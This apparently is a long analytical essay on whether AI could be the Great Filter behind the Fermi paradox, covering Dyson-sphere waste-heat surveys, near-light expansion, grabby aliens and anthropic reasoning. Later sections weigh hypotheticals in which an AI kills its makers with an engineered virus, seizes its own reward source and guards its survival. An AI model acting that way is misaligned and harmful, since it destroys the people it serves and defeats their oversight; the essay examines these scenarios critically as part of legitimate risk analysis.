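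### Why this does not make AI safe

*What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a forum post from November 2010, argued that one other technological civilisation in the observable universe should be enough to leave visible traces. Since we see no signs of paperclip-making AIs, it suggested, unfriendly AI might not be the danger we should worry about most.

The absence of visible AIs is reassuring only if other civilisations have had the chance to build one. If the filter is early, we may be the first to try, and the sky would look the same whether AI kills its makers 1% or 99% of the time. Lewis gave the example of a planet with a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving its own AI. In that case, we would see no other civilisations, but building the AI would still probably be fatal.

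A later post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, avoids this reply by assuming that we are not unique. Something must then stop civilisations before they grow by another factor of 100,000 to 10 million, and it can't be an AI that consumes without limit. The inference is reasonable if the assumption is right, but it depends almost entirely on that assumption, which a civilisation that really was alone would find just as natural.

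Even a late filter wouldn't rule out death by AI. It would be evidence against AIs that spread, but an AI could destroy its makers without spreading. We also can't infer from the silence whether AIs that spread would be hostile. A participant in the discussion of Lewis's post noted that a friendly superintelligence would presumably expand too. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a future in which a hostile AI spreads and a 10% chance to one in which a friendly AI does. If the empty sky makes them cut the first to 3%, they should also cut the second to 1%. Hostile AI would still be three times as likely as friendly AI among the futures in which AI spreads, and a good future in space would be much less likely than they had thought.

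### Looking for waste heat in other galaxies

Astronomers can partly test the objection's assumption that a spreading AI would be visible. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson described how a civilisation might surround its star with collectors, now called a Dyson sphere. The mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would form one. A Dyson sphere can't hide by absorbing all the light, because energy doesn't disappear when a machine uses it. In Wright and colleagues' energy budget, a civilisation whose energy use is steady must get rid of as much energy as it collects and generates, and most of that would naturally leave as heat.

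The temperature of the outer surface determines which wavelengths to search. A complete sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance would settle at about 390 kelvin and glow most brightly in the mid-infrared, at wavelengths around ten times longer than red light. The WISE satellite wasn't designed to look for aliens, but it mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres, which covers the right part of the spectrum.

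The best evidence about our own Galaxy comes from the Solar System. A spreading AI a few million years older than us would have had time to get here, yet nothing has dismantled Mercury for material. Wright and colleagues hoped that the G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) might extend Hart's Fact A, the absence of aliens on Earth, to distant galaxies.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Reddest Extended Sources in WISE*, reported results for the 100,000 galaxies that appeared to WISE as more than points of light. They compared each one with an ordinary elliptical galaxy, which has little dust, and attributed any extra infrared to machines. This model is wrong for spiral galaxies, where dust absorbs starlight and gives off heat much as the machines would. The error is conservative, however, because it overstates the possible alien heat. No galaxy gave off waste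 heat equal to more than 85% of its starlight. Fifty had estimates above 50%, and if all of these prove natural, the limit for the whole sample falls to 50%.

*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) re-examines nearby galaxies using newer catalogues based on a longer run of the satellite's observations. It combines the limits for individual galaxies with a standard statistical rule. If none of N objects searched has some property, then with 95% confidence the share of all such objects that has it is below about 3/N. For the 2015 sample, this implies that fewer than one galaxy in 33,000 contains machines that use more than 85% of its starlight and release it at these wavelengths. If the average galaxy has produced a thousand civilisations at our stage, the sample covers a hundred million of them, and no more than about three in a hundred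 million can have led to such a takeover.

The rule treats each galaxy as a separate trial. That is fair for machines that stay within one galaxy, but machines that travel between galaxies would take over whole neighbourhoods. Since our own galaxy has not been taken over, its neighbours are less likely to have been, which weakens the evidence but does not remove it. In Kipping's half-full universe, with fronts moving at a tenth of light speed and the earlier start time, a rough calculation suggests that about 10% of galaxies 300 million light-years away should already look taken. If most of the sample were at about that distance, thousands of its galaxies should look taken. Fronts that move at close to the speed of light would be much harder to see in advance, because they arrive soon after the first sign of them.

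The survey is much less informative about partial use. If machines had enclosed one star in five, or some twenty billion stars in a galaxy like ours, the galaxy's waste heat would be about 20% of its starlight, far below either limit. An AI that wanted everything in reach would presumably soon move on to the remaining stars, but one that had started recently might not have finished.

Colder machines could also escape detection. A sphere around the Sun at a hundred times the Earth's distance would be only about 40 degrees above absolute zero and would shine most brightly at around 74 micrometres, more than three times the longest wavelength WISE measured. The budget also applies only to energy in use. Machines that stored energy, or sent it away in some form other than heat, would give off less heat.

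### Looking for waste heat around stars

Searches of individual stars could find an AI that had never left its home star. Project Hephaistos, at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres by searching for stars that are brighter in the infrared than expected. Its first paper, in 2022, set upper limits on the number of partial Dyson spheres out to about 16,000 light-years. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, describe those limits as relatively weak except for spheres that cover nearly the whole star, because natural sources can also produce excess infrared light. Young stars still surrounded by dust are among the worst sources of false positives.

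The project's second paper, in 2024, reported a search of about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years that found seven candidates. All were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Between 7% and 17% of each one's light seemed to come out as infrared, at temperatures that would suit a partial sphere. Dust from colliding planets could produce a similar glow, but the few red dwarfs known to have so much dust also show signs of youth, and none of the candidates showed obvious ones. A later search of the project's stars added three candidates.

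A simpler explanation was that the heat came from distant galaxies almost behind the stars. WISE's images at the two longest wavelengths are so blurred that a star and a galaxy in that position appear as one object. Some galaxies contain a huge black hole surrounded by hot dust, which makes them bright at those wavelengths and faint at others. The astronomer Andrew Blain estimated in 2024 that such galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven original candidates.

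Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*, examined candidate G with networks of radio telescopes. They found that the radio source near the star is the active centre of a background galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Garrett also proposed AI as a late filter in 2024.

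In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked the other nine using existing observations. They compared each star's precise position with the centre of the infrared glow, after allowing for the star's movement between the two measurements. A gap between the positions suggests that the heat comes from another object. Candidates D and E passed, but the method cannot detect another object that lines up too closely with the star.

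Zackrisson and colleagues had meanwhile pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at those two. Its much sharper images showed a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. The star was brighter at the shortest wavelength they used, but the galaxy dominated at the longer ones. The galaxy behind candidate D probably has a dust-wrapped black hole, while the one behind E is forming stars rapidly. A Dyson sphere or debris disc would have looked like a single point at the star's distance, so neither could be the main source of the heat.

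| Candidates | Evidence of a background object, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E and G | Confirmed galaxy |
| B and C | Strong |
| A | Suggestive, from a nearby radio source |
| H and J | Marginal |
| F and I | No clear sign |

Candidates F and I are still unexplained, but a background galaxy is the obvious guess for each, judging by the other candidates. D and E also show that a candidate can pass every test with older data and still be a chance alignment.

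Even if all ten are natural, the search is fairly weak evidence about AIs that stay around their home stars. It covered five million stars, about one in 20,000 of those in the Galaxy. If a thousand AIs, scattered at random, had each partly enclosed one star, the chance that the sample included any of them would be about 5%. By the 3/N rule, finding none would allow up to 60,000 in the Galaxy, and more if the search misses some. The sample was also drawn from stars detected in visible light, so it would not include a star inside a complete sphere.

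An AI that had spread across the whole Galaxy would be much easier to detect. If it had partly enclosed even one star in a thousand, about 5,000 of the stars in the sample should have an infrared excess, but the search found only ten that seemed worth a closer look.

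## Expansion too fast to see coming

Searches for waste heat can find a spreading AI only if its light reaches us well before its machines do, so they would probably miss one that spreads at almost the speed of light. Observers like us can also arise only where no such machines have arrived. A commenter on Lewis's *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concluded that every civilisation could go through an intelligence explosion and we would still see nothing, because we could exist only in the last part of the universe that nobody had used up.

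### How much warning

Suppose that an AI begins to expand at a distance d from us and that its front moves at speed v. The first light from the expansion takes a time d/c to reach us, where c is the speed of light, and the front takes d/v. The difference is the warning we would get:

d/v − d/c = d(1/v − 1/c)

| Speed of the front | Warning from 100,000 light-years away | Warning from a billion light-years away |
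|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 900,000 years | 9 billion years |
| 0.5c | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 0.99c | about 1,010 years | about 10 million years |
| 0.999c | about 100 years | about 1 million years |

The Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across. The participant expected fewer than 200 years to pass between a civilisation's first detectable signals and its intelligence explosion. If the civilisation then expanded at 0.999c, observers on the far side of the Galaxy would have about 300 years to notice anything, and few of them would be looking at the right time. Observers would have much longer to notice expansions from other galaxies, but even a million years is short compared with the billions of years in which an expansion could have begun.

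It is uncertain whether machines can move that fast. Another participant expected the thin matter in space to destroy any probe at 0.999c. The proposer replied that accelerators already give particles 7,500 times their rest energy, while 0.999c requires only 22 times, and thought that stopping would be the hard part. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket formula, even a perfect rocket, with exhaust that leaves at the speed of light, would have to set out with 45 times the mass that arrives in order to stop from 0.999c, compared with 14 times from 0.99c.

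Pauses to build new probes would also lengthen the warning. If probes flew at 0.999c but stopped every 100 light-years for ten years to build the next generation, the front would average 0.91c, and the warning from across the Galaxy would be about 10,000 years instead of 100. An AI could avoid this by sending probes straight to distant targets.

### The chance of an empty sky

How likely we are to see an expansion depends on the number of expansions as well as the length of the warning. Let X again be the average number of fronts that would have reached us by now if they didn't affect one another. The chance that none has reached us is then exp(−X).

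Take a universe that doesn't expand, in which expanders arise at random times and places. A front that set out a time t ago has reached us if it started within a distance vt, and its light has reached us if it started within ct. The larger sphere has c³/v³ times the volume of the smaller one. Since this ratio is the same for every departure time, the average number of expanders whose light has reached us is Xc³/v³. The fronts of X of these would have reached us too, which leaves X(c³/v³ − 1) that we could see but that haven't arrived. Expanders arise independently, so the chance that we see none, given that none has reached us, is

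exp(−X(c³/v³ − 1))

| Speed of the front | X = 0.1 (universe 10% full) | X = 1 (63% full) | X = 10 (99.995% full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | effectively zero |
| 0.5c | 50% | 0.1% | 4 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9c | 96% | 69% | 2% |
| 0.99c | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

The chance of an empty sky therefore depends heavily on how fast the fronts move. If the universe is half full and the fronts move at a tenth of light speed, as in one of Kipping's examples, that chance is about 10⁻³⁰¹, though Kipping doesn't assume that the machines would be visible. For an empty sky to be more likely than not in a half-full universe, the fronts must move at more than about 79% of light speed.

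The result also holds in an expanding universe. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, give the share of space that no expander has reached as exp(−αv³s) and the average number of visible expanders as α(1 − v³)s, where α sets how often expanders arise, v is their speed as a fraction of light speed, and s is the volume of our past light cone weighted by when life could have appeared. Dividing the average number of visible expanders by αv³s gives 1/v³ − 1, as before. The expansion of the universe cancels out because it affects the light and the front in the same way, as long as the front keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies it passes.

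Both versions assume that every expander moves at the same speed. If X is 1 and all the fronts move at 0.99c, the chance of an empty sky is 97%. Adding an equal number of expanders moving at 0.5c would lower it to 39%. The explanation therefore requires nearly every AI to be fast, a uniformity requirement much like Hart's. This one is more reasonable than most, since any AI trying to gather as much matter as possible has the same reason to hurry. But some AIs might decide that the last few per cent of speed aren't worth the resources.

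The formula also assumes that an expansion is visible from the start and that we would notice every one. But an AI that had taken over only a few stars in another galaxy would be very hard to see, and any delay before an expansion becomes noticeable shortens the warning by the same amount. At 0.99c, an expansion starting 100 million light-years away gives about a million years of warning, so a million-year delay would leave no warning. The formula therefore underestimates the chance that we would see an empty sky.

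Machines that could travel faster than light would give no warning. Kipping's calculations include such speeds for completeness, because physicists have proposed ways around the limit. In the static version of the model, fronts moving at ten times light speed would need only a thousandth as many expanders to fill the universe as quickly as fronts moving at light speed. Observers like us would then have to be among the first anywhere, since hardly anyone could arise after the first launch. This would explain the silence, but under relativity, faster-than-light travel would generally allow signals to be sent into the past, which is a strong reason to doubt that it is possible. The explanation would also need an even stronger early filter, because almost no civilisation can have launched such machines in the past 13.8 billion years.

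### Why we might expect to live earlier

A participant in the same discussion objected that if expanders were common and fast, they would have filled the universe long ago. Few new civilisations could have arisen after that, so most civilisations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. On this view, fast expansion explains why we see no expanders but makes it surprising that we exist so late.

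The strength of this objection depends on X. In the static version of Kipping's model with a start time of 9.3 billion years ago, X grows with the fourth power of the time since then. If X is 100 today, it passed 1 about 6.4 billion years ago, and half of all civilisations that ever arise outside a front would have arisen by about 8 billion years ago, so it would be extraordinary for us to appear now. If X is 1 today, we are later than about 93% of them, which is a much milder coincidence.

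It is milder still if civilisations were rare in the early universe. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), Olson calculated when intelligent life should appear if nobody expands. The average date is between 14.9 and 17.1 billion years after the Big Bang, depending on assumptions about cosmic catastrophes, with a spread of about 5 billion years either way. He took the universe to be 13.75 billion years old, which would make us slightly early but not unusual. If some civilisations do expand, they prevent later ones from arising. Olson's *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) explains that civilisations like ours then appear at the rate without expansion multiplied by the share of space that is still free. Our date therefore fits well with a universe that is filling up at about the present time, but not with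 one that filled billions of years ago.

The participant who proposed expansion at nearly the speed of light admitted that the timing of our appearance in the universe was worrying, but asked whether we are in fact late. One well-known model starts from the premise that we are surprisingly early.

### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, stop civilisations like ours from arising there, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. A self-improving AI that destroyed its makers and spread would count as one. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that Daniel Varga, a reader of his blog, suggested in 2008 that we could see such an expansion only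 when it had nearly reached us. Hanson and colleagues added a way to estimate how common grabby civilisations are and how fast they expand.

Their argument begins with the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. If evolution has to pass n steps, each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of passing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

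Grabby civilisations would explain why we are here so early. If they fill the universe over the next several billion years, the planets of long-lived stars will never produce a civilisation like ours, so everyone who sees an empty sky must live early in the universe's history.

The model has three inputs. One is the number of hard steps, which can be estimated from Earth's history. Like Hanson's successful burglar, planets that complete every step in time should on average spend about the same time on each one and have about that much time left over. Earth will be habitable for roughly 5.4 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion remain. With e hard steps, the expected time left over is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years, so e is about 4. The same calculation using the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gives 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and consider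 anything from three to twelve plausible.

They estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our current date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. The method doesn't require humanity to become one. They compare it to judging a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, which is evidence even if you never jump.

We see no grabby civilisations, which puts a lower limit on how fast they expand. Visible grabby regions would typically look much larger than the full Moon, so Hanson and colleagues think we would have noticed them. Speeds below about a third of light speed are hard to reconcile with our seeing none, and they conclude that the true speed is more than half of light speed. Even half may be too slow, because in their example with six hard steps and fronts moving at that speed, at least three-quarters of new grabby civilisations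 can already see another one.

With Hanson and colleagues' preferred numbers, grabby civilisations now control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. If these civilisations change their regions too subtly for us to have noticed, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could then look for long circular arcs where changed and unchanged regions meet.

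The model shows how spreading AIs could exist without our seeing them, but it gives less support to the view that AI is the Great Filter. With six hard steps and expansion at near-light speed, we should expect at least one other civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 ordinary civilisations for each grabby one. If one civilisation in ten builds an AI that spreads, the expected number is below 0.001. The Galaxy would then be quiet because almost nobody else had reached our stage, and nearly all of the filter would come before that stage.

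### The dispute over hard steps

The evidence for hard steps is suggestive. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates as the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average about 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest, so they are spaced roughly as evenly as the hard-steps model predicts.

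Mills and colleagues think changes in the planet could also explain this timing. If animals could not have lived on the early Earth, for example, we can infer little from their late arrival about how improbable they were. Humans might then have appeared late in Earth's habitable life because the conditions they needed had only recently arisen. They also argue that an event that seems to have happened only once need not have been improbable. A trait might have evolved in several lineages, only one of which survived. They claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

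If they are right, a planet where life has ten times as long to evolve need not be anything like a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most planets that produce a civilisation might do so at about the same age, and the date of our appearance would then be as ordinary as it is in Olson's calculation. The grabby aliens model would lose its main evidence that expanders exist. The argument that fast expanders would be hard to see would still hold, because neither the warning time nor the formula for an empty sky depends on how evolution works.

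Even with hard steps, the deadline may not explain very well why we appeared when we did. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022) considers a universe that is habitable from 5 billion years after the Big Bang and full by 20 billion. A planet of a long-lived star still gets 15 billion years, about three times as long as Earth. If there are six hard steps, it has about 729 times Earth's chance of completing them. The deadline has to come fairly soon to make a planet like ours typical. Red dwarf planets may also be less suitable for life, in which case our date needs less explaining.

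### Observers who do not exist

How well near-light expansion explains the silence also depends on how we treat places where no observers remain. Suppose that on average one expander has arisen in our past light cone. There is then a 37% chance that none has arisen, whatever their speed. Speed matters only in the other 63% of cases. Observers here would usually see slow expanders, but very fast ones would usually have arrived already, leaving no observers here. The formula for an empty sky leaves out the cases where expanders have already arrived.

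SSA gives a reason to leave them out, since it counts only observers who actually exist. If the reference class is civilisations at our stage today, the formula gives the share of them with an empty sky, so SSA supports the argument from fast expansion. Kipping notes that even a universe 99.999% full would then be compatible with our existence, because an infinite universe always has some gaps and civilisations like ours would arise only there. But if the class includes civilisations at our stage at every date, the objection about our late arrival returns, and SSA counts against a universe that filled long ago.

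The reference class could also include observers who live behind the fronts. Aaronson thinks there would probably be trillions of times as many experiences there as outside, and says that Hanson has no explanation for why ours should be among the few outside. On this version of SSA, our being human is strong evidence against expanders with large populations, but no evidence against an AI that fills galaxies with machines that experience nothing.

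Grace argues that leaving AIs out of the reference class leads uncomfortably to the doomsday argument. If we are typical of all the humans who will ever live, a future with vastly more humans is unlikely, because nearly all humans would then live after us. The argument favours any future in which humanity ends soon, including one in which an AI replaces us.

### What SIA favours

SIA gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers in our situation, which strengthens Grace's case that we probably won't build an AI that takes over the reachable universe. If we are about to build one, ours is the only civilisation at this stage in roughly our past light cone. If instead something stops civilisations at our stage, the same volume could contain a million of them, and SIA would favour that hypothesis by a million to one. Like the empty sky, this is equally strong evidence against friendly and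 hostile AIs that spread, but it isn't evidence against a hostile AI that stays at home.

Kipping uses SIA to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the universe probably contains many expanders. For a given speed and start time, X is proportional to the spawn rate λ, so we can write it as kλ. The share of galaxies that are still free is then exp(−kλ). Kipping assumes that civilisations like ours arise at a rate proportional to λ, since whatever makes expanders common should also make their makers common. The number of civilisations in our position is then proportional to

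λ exp(−kλ)

The slope of this expression is (1 − kλ) exp(−kλ), which is zero when kλ = 1. SIA therefore gives most weight to a universe that is 1 − 1/e full, or about 63%. If λ is much lower, few civilisations arise, and if it is much higher, they have hardly any room. The number of civilisations in our position falls much faster above this peak than below it. Raising kλ from 1 to 10 cuts that number by a factor of about 800, while lowering kλ to 0.1 cuts it by a factor of four.

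Grace and Kipping differ because λ combines two quantities, the rate at which civilisations reach our stage and the chance q that each one produces an expander. Let G be the average number of civilisations that got to our stage early enough and near enough for an expansion front from them to have reached us by now. Then X = qG, and the number of civilisations in our position is proportional to G exp(−qG).

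| Chance that a civilisation produces an expander (q) | Civilisations near and early enough (G) | How full the universe is | Relative number in our position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 99.995% | 0.005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | practically full | 4 × 10⁻³⁹ |

Kipping in effect holds q fixed and varies G. For either value of q in the table, the best universe is 63% full. Grace compares different values of q. The best universe with q at 1 in 1,000 has a hundred times as many civilisations in our position as the best one with q at 1 in 10. The two results are compatible because SIA can favour a universe with many expanders and still imply that any particular civilisation, including ours, is unlikely to produce one.

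Kipping also suggests that SIA supports the existence of expanders in general. Without them, SIA implies that we should expect a crowded universe, and we see no sign of one, so something must be limiting the number of civilisations. But a universe full of civilisations that never expand would have even more observers in our position, and we could easily have missed those civilisations. Kipping accepts that expanders are only one possible explanation.

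Olson and Ord calculated how far SIA should change someone's beliefs. If the rate at which civilisations reach our stage could lie anywhere in a very wide range, applying SIA means dividing the original probability of each value of q by q and rescaling the results to add up to one. Someone who initially thought q was equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000 should end up about 99% sure that it is 1 in 1,000. The shift depends on that wide range, because if we already knew that civilisations were extremely rare, expanders would take up almost no room at any value of q, and SIA would give us no reason to prefer a low one.

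Their result also raises the estimated chance of failure in general. If a civilisation has to survive several independent dangers before it can expand, SIA lowers the estimated chance of surviving each one by the same rule. It therefore raises the estimated danger from war, disease and an AI that never spreads, without favouring any one of these explanations over the others. We could reverse the shift only by starting to expand ourselves.

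### SIA and the empty sky

Before we look at the sky, SIA favours slow expansion over near-light expansion, because slow fronts leave more room for civilisations like ours. Olson and Ord's rule divides the original probability of each speed v by v³. Someone who initially thought 0.1c and 0.9c equally likely should become 99.9% sure of the lower speed. Olson and Ord think this makes SIA testable, since it predicts that engineers will run into unexpected trouble well before they can build very fast spacecraft.

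Slow expanders would also be easy to see, so finding none works against the shift toward lower speeds. If a search would have found a fraction φ of the expanders whose light has reached us, the divisor becomes v³ + φ(1 − v³) instead of v³. The same person would then be 98.5% sure of the lower speed if the search would have found 1% of them, 63% sure if it would have found half, and back to 50% if it would have found all of them. Olson and Ord leave open how much existing astronomy would have found. Even a perfect search would only return people to their original view of speed, and it wouldn't change what SIA implies about q.

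The empty sky also changes Kipping's result. His figure of 63% is based only on the fact that no front has reached us. If we would also have seen any front on its way, the number of civilisations in our position is proportional to λ exp(−kλc³/v³), which is largest when kλ = v³/c³. At that value, the universe is still 62% full if fronts move at 0.99c, but only 12% full at 0.5c and 0.1% full at 0.1c.

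Cook applied both rules to a version of the grabby aliens model with many uncertain quantities. Under SIA, many grabby civilisations will almost certainly arise in the part of the universe we could still reach. Under SSA, with a reference class of civilisations that haven't yet expanded, Cook is about 85% confident that none will. The SSA result reverses for anyone who is certain that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life, because we then seem to have appeared so early that a deadline is needed to explain it.

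One of the simulated universes that fit best under SIA shows how Grace's and Kipping's arguments can both hold. Only about 2.5% of civilisations become grabby, but they already control 22% of space. Their light has reached 35% of space, so none are visible from about five-sixths of the space they don't control. In that universe, the chance that light from a grabby civilisation first reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

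## AI that leaves nothing to see

An AI that spreads at nearly the speed of light stays hidden only until it arrives, but one that never spreads, or spreads without using much energy, could stay hidden permanently. It might break down soon after its makers die, survive undetected around one star, or watch the Galaxy and stop anyone else from expanding. Most of these outcomes would explain the silence only if they happened in nearly every case. They also require an AI that is dangerous enough to destroy its makers but unwilling or unable to use the resources around it.

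### AI before spaceflight

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) compares how fast AI and spaceflight develop. AI depends mainly on data and computing, and a system that can improve itself meets few physical obstacles. Spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the harshness of space. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a settlement that could survive without Earth may take centuries. If other species develop the two in the same order, superintelligence arrives while one disaster can still reach everybody, which is why Garrett estimates that their technical civilisations last only 100 to 200 years.

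He then puts that lifetime, L, into Drake's equation. The astronomical terms multiply to about 0.1 per year, and optimistic values for the origin of life, intelligence and technology multiply to another 0.1. The number of civilisations transmitting today is therefore N = 0.01L, or one or two. Radio telescopes that cover only a small patch of sky at a time would probably miss them.

The same figures imply that a new civilisation appears in our Galaxy every hundred years, or 50 million over the past 5 billion years. For an even chance that none of them led to an expander, each one's chance of doing so must be below about 1 in 72 million. Assuming a short average lifetime means assuming that AI destroys civilisations this reliably, so it doesn't explain how AI could do so. If just one civilisation in ten million survived its AI and kept transmitting for a billion years, the average lifetime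 would rise by 100 years.

Garrett notes that biologists suggest far lower values for the terms about life. Replacing the second 0.1 with one in a hundred million gives five civilisations in 5 billion years, which leaves little need for a late filter.

Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. In one, rival groups build AI into their weapons before it is superintelligent, and it makes decisions so fast that a conflict escalates into a nuclear war nobody intended. Such a war might destroy both the makers and their AI. But this is the war-and-extinction filter with faster escalation, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It could harm the AI more than its makers, because the AI needs electricity and chip factories and people can live without them. The survivors could later build AI again.

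In the other, a superintelligent AI sees its makers as a nuisance that takes up energy and space, and releases an engineered virus that leaves the power stations, the factories and the AI intact. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its makers' support, and accepts that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. The slow progress of spaceflight leaves the makers exposed, but it would matter much less to machines that need no air or food.

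Garrett's conclusion assumes that the calamity ends the machines as well. He also takes the absence of visible civilisations using the energy of whole stars or galaxies as support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. That absence suggests that something prevents visible expansion, but an early filter would produce the same absence. AI explains it only if something also ends or confines the AI in practically all of those 50 million cases.

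### Machines that can't manage alone

An AI might kill its makers before it could do without them. If it could release a virus but couldn't make microchips, for example, it would stop working once its spare parts ran out. According to Ivliev, machines that kept an industry going away from their home planet would need to plan for the long term, build and repair things, process local materials, make at least some critical components, run computers for centuries and launch interstellar probes. Humanity has no such machines yet, and Ivliev roughly guesses that they are 50 to 200 years away.

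One reader suggested a different flaw in the discussion of Walton's *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. An AI might copy its makers' skills well enough to destroy them but still make occasional mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and one of those mistakes would eventually destroy the AI too. The reader called this pure speculation, but we can at least calculate how soon the mistake would have to happen.

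Suppose an AI has the same chance of breaking down each year after its makers die, and needs 100 years to rebuild their industry and launch its first probes.

| Average time before an AI breaks down | Share that last 100 years | Number out of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 in 490 million | 0.1 |
| 10 years | 1 in 22,000 | 2,300 |
| 20 years | 1 in 150 | 340,000 |
| 50 years | 1 in 7 | 6.8 million |

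The average has to be below about five and a half years for an even chance that none gets through, and shorter still if some AIs are sturdier than others.

An AI that can plan the death of an entire species can presumably work out that it needs chip factories, so it would also have a good reason to keep cooperating until robots ran them. The explanation therefore requires AIs with great destructive skill and very poor foresight. There may be many of those, but any AI that planned better could survive and expand into space.

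Another reader in the same discussion wondered whether space is the Great Filter, even for AI, because every environment there is hostile. Somebody replied that machines are already leaving our solar system, and that an AI unable to colonise space would not be very frightening. But such an AI could still be dangerous, since a virus is much easier to make than a self-copying factory. The reply is fair if the AI is as capable as most accounts of human extinction assume.

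### Machines that stop when nobody needs them

In Dougan's version, the makers die out gradually and without violence. The average number of children per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. If the average settles at 1.35, as Dougan assumes, the world's population would peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, fall to 1 billion by 2300, and drop below 10,000 around 3000. Dougan expects the same elsewhere, because any species that builds a civilisation will have escaped its predators, cured most childhood diseases, learned to control its own reproduction and found other things to do.

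The forecast treats humanity as one population with one fertility rate. If one person in a thousand belonged to a community that kept growing by 1% a year, that community would go from 10 million people to 10 billion in about 700 years, before the rest had finished dying out. Low fertility would have to affect every group on a planet to empty it, and would have to do the same on nearly every other planet with a civilization to explain the Fermi paradox.

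Dougan argues that the machines would stop too because they would never become conscious, but a machine doesn't need to be conscious to keep running. A self-copying probe needs instructions and energy, and it would follow the instructions even if nobody were alive to receive its reports. The makers would also have centuries to launch one during their slow decline.

Dougan treats the lack of any sign of aliens as evidence that machines don't become conscious, since we would otherwise see them colonising the universe. This inference holds only if many civilisations have built advanced machines.

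### An AI that rewards itself

A system that learns from rewards might learn that the surest way to get a high reward is to take control of the source. In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied ideal agents with access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter the information it receives from the world. An agent that seeks reward uses the box to give itself the highest reward all the time, and the outside world then matters to it only because something there could interrupt the reward.

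This filter could apply to many civilizations, because species with very different cultures might all train machines by reward, and such training can lead an AI to secure the reward without doing its task. The order of events is a problem for this explanation. If the AI learns to do this while its makers are still in charge, they can switch off the useless product and build a better one. It ends them only if it kills them before they can intervene, perhaps to stop them from taking the reward away. To leave nothing to see, it must then either neglect its own upkeep or need no more than it can get at home.

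An AI that plans well wouldn't neglect its upkeep. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable conditions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves like one whose only task is to survive, because its reward ends if it is destroyed. Such an agent is much like the AI that guards a single paperclip, which would settle the Galaxy only if doing so were extremely safe. If its reward is a number with no upper limit, it might also seek more and more memory to store a bigger number.

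An AI might act before it loses interest in everything. A commenter on Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016) thought that AIs may halt for many reasons, but that this doesn't explain the paradox because an AI could first make self-copying probes that would carry on without it.

Some AIs would have no reason to tamper with their own reward. For example, an AI that judges plans by how many paperclips they produce can predict that tampering will produce none. Reward tampering could keep many AIs from expanding, but it is hard to see how it could stop all but one in 72 million.

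### Contemplative machines

In other explanations, the AI survives. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggest that intelligence may be biological only briefly, before machines take over and last for billions of years. Because the machines need no air or water, they may prefer deep space, where they can build large structures in zero gravity. Rees and Livio don't expect natural selection to shape machines as it shaped our ancestors, so the machines need not be aggressive or expansionist. They might lead quiet, contemplative lives, in which case their long lifespans wouldn't make the Fermi paradox much worse.

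Even if machines need not be expansionist, some could be. Rees and Livio also say that we won't be able to fathom the machines' motives, which makes it hard to be confident that they all prefer contemplation.

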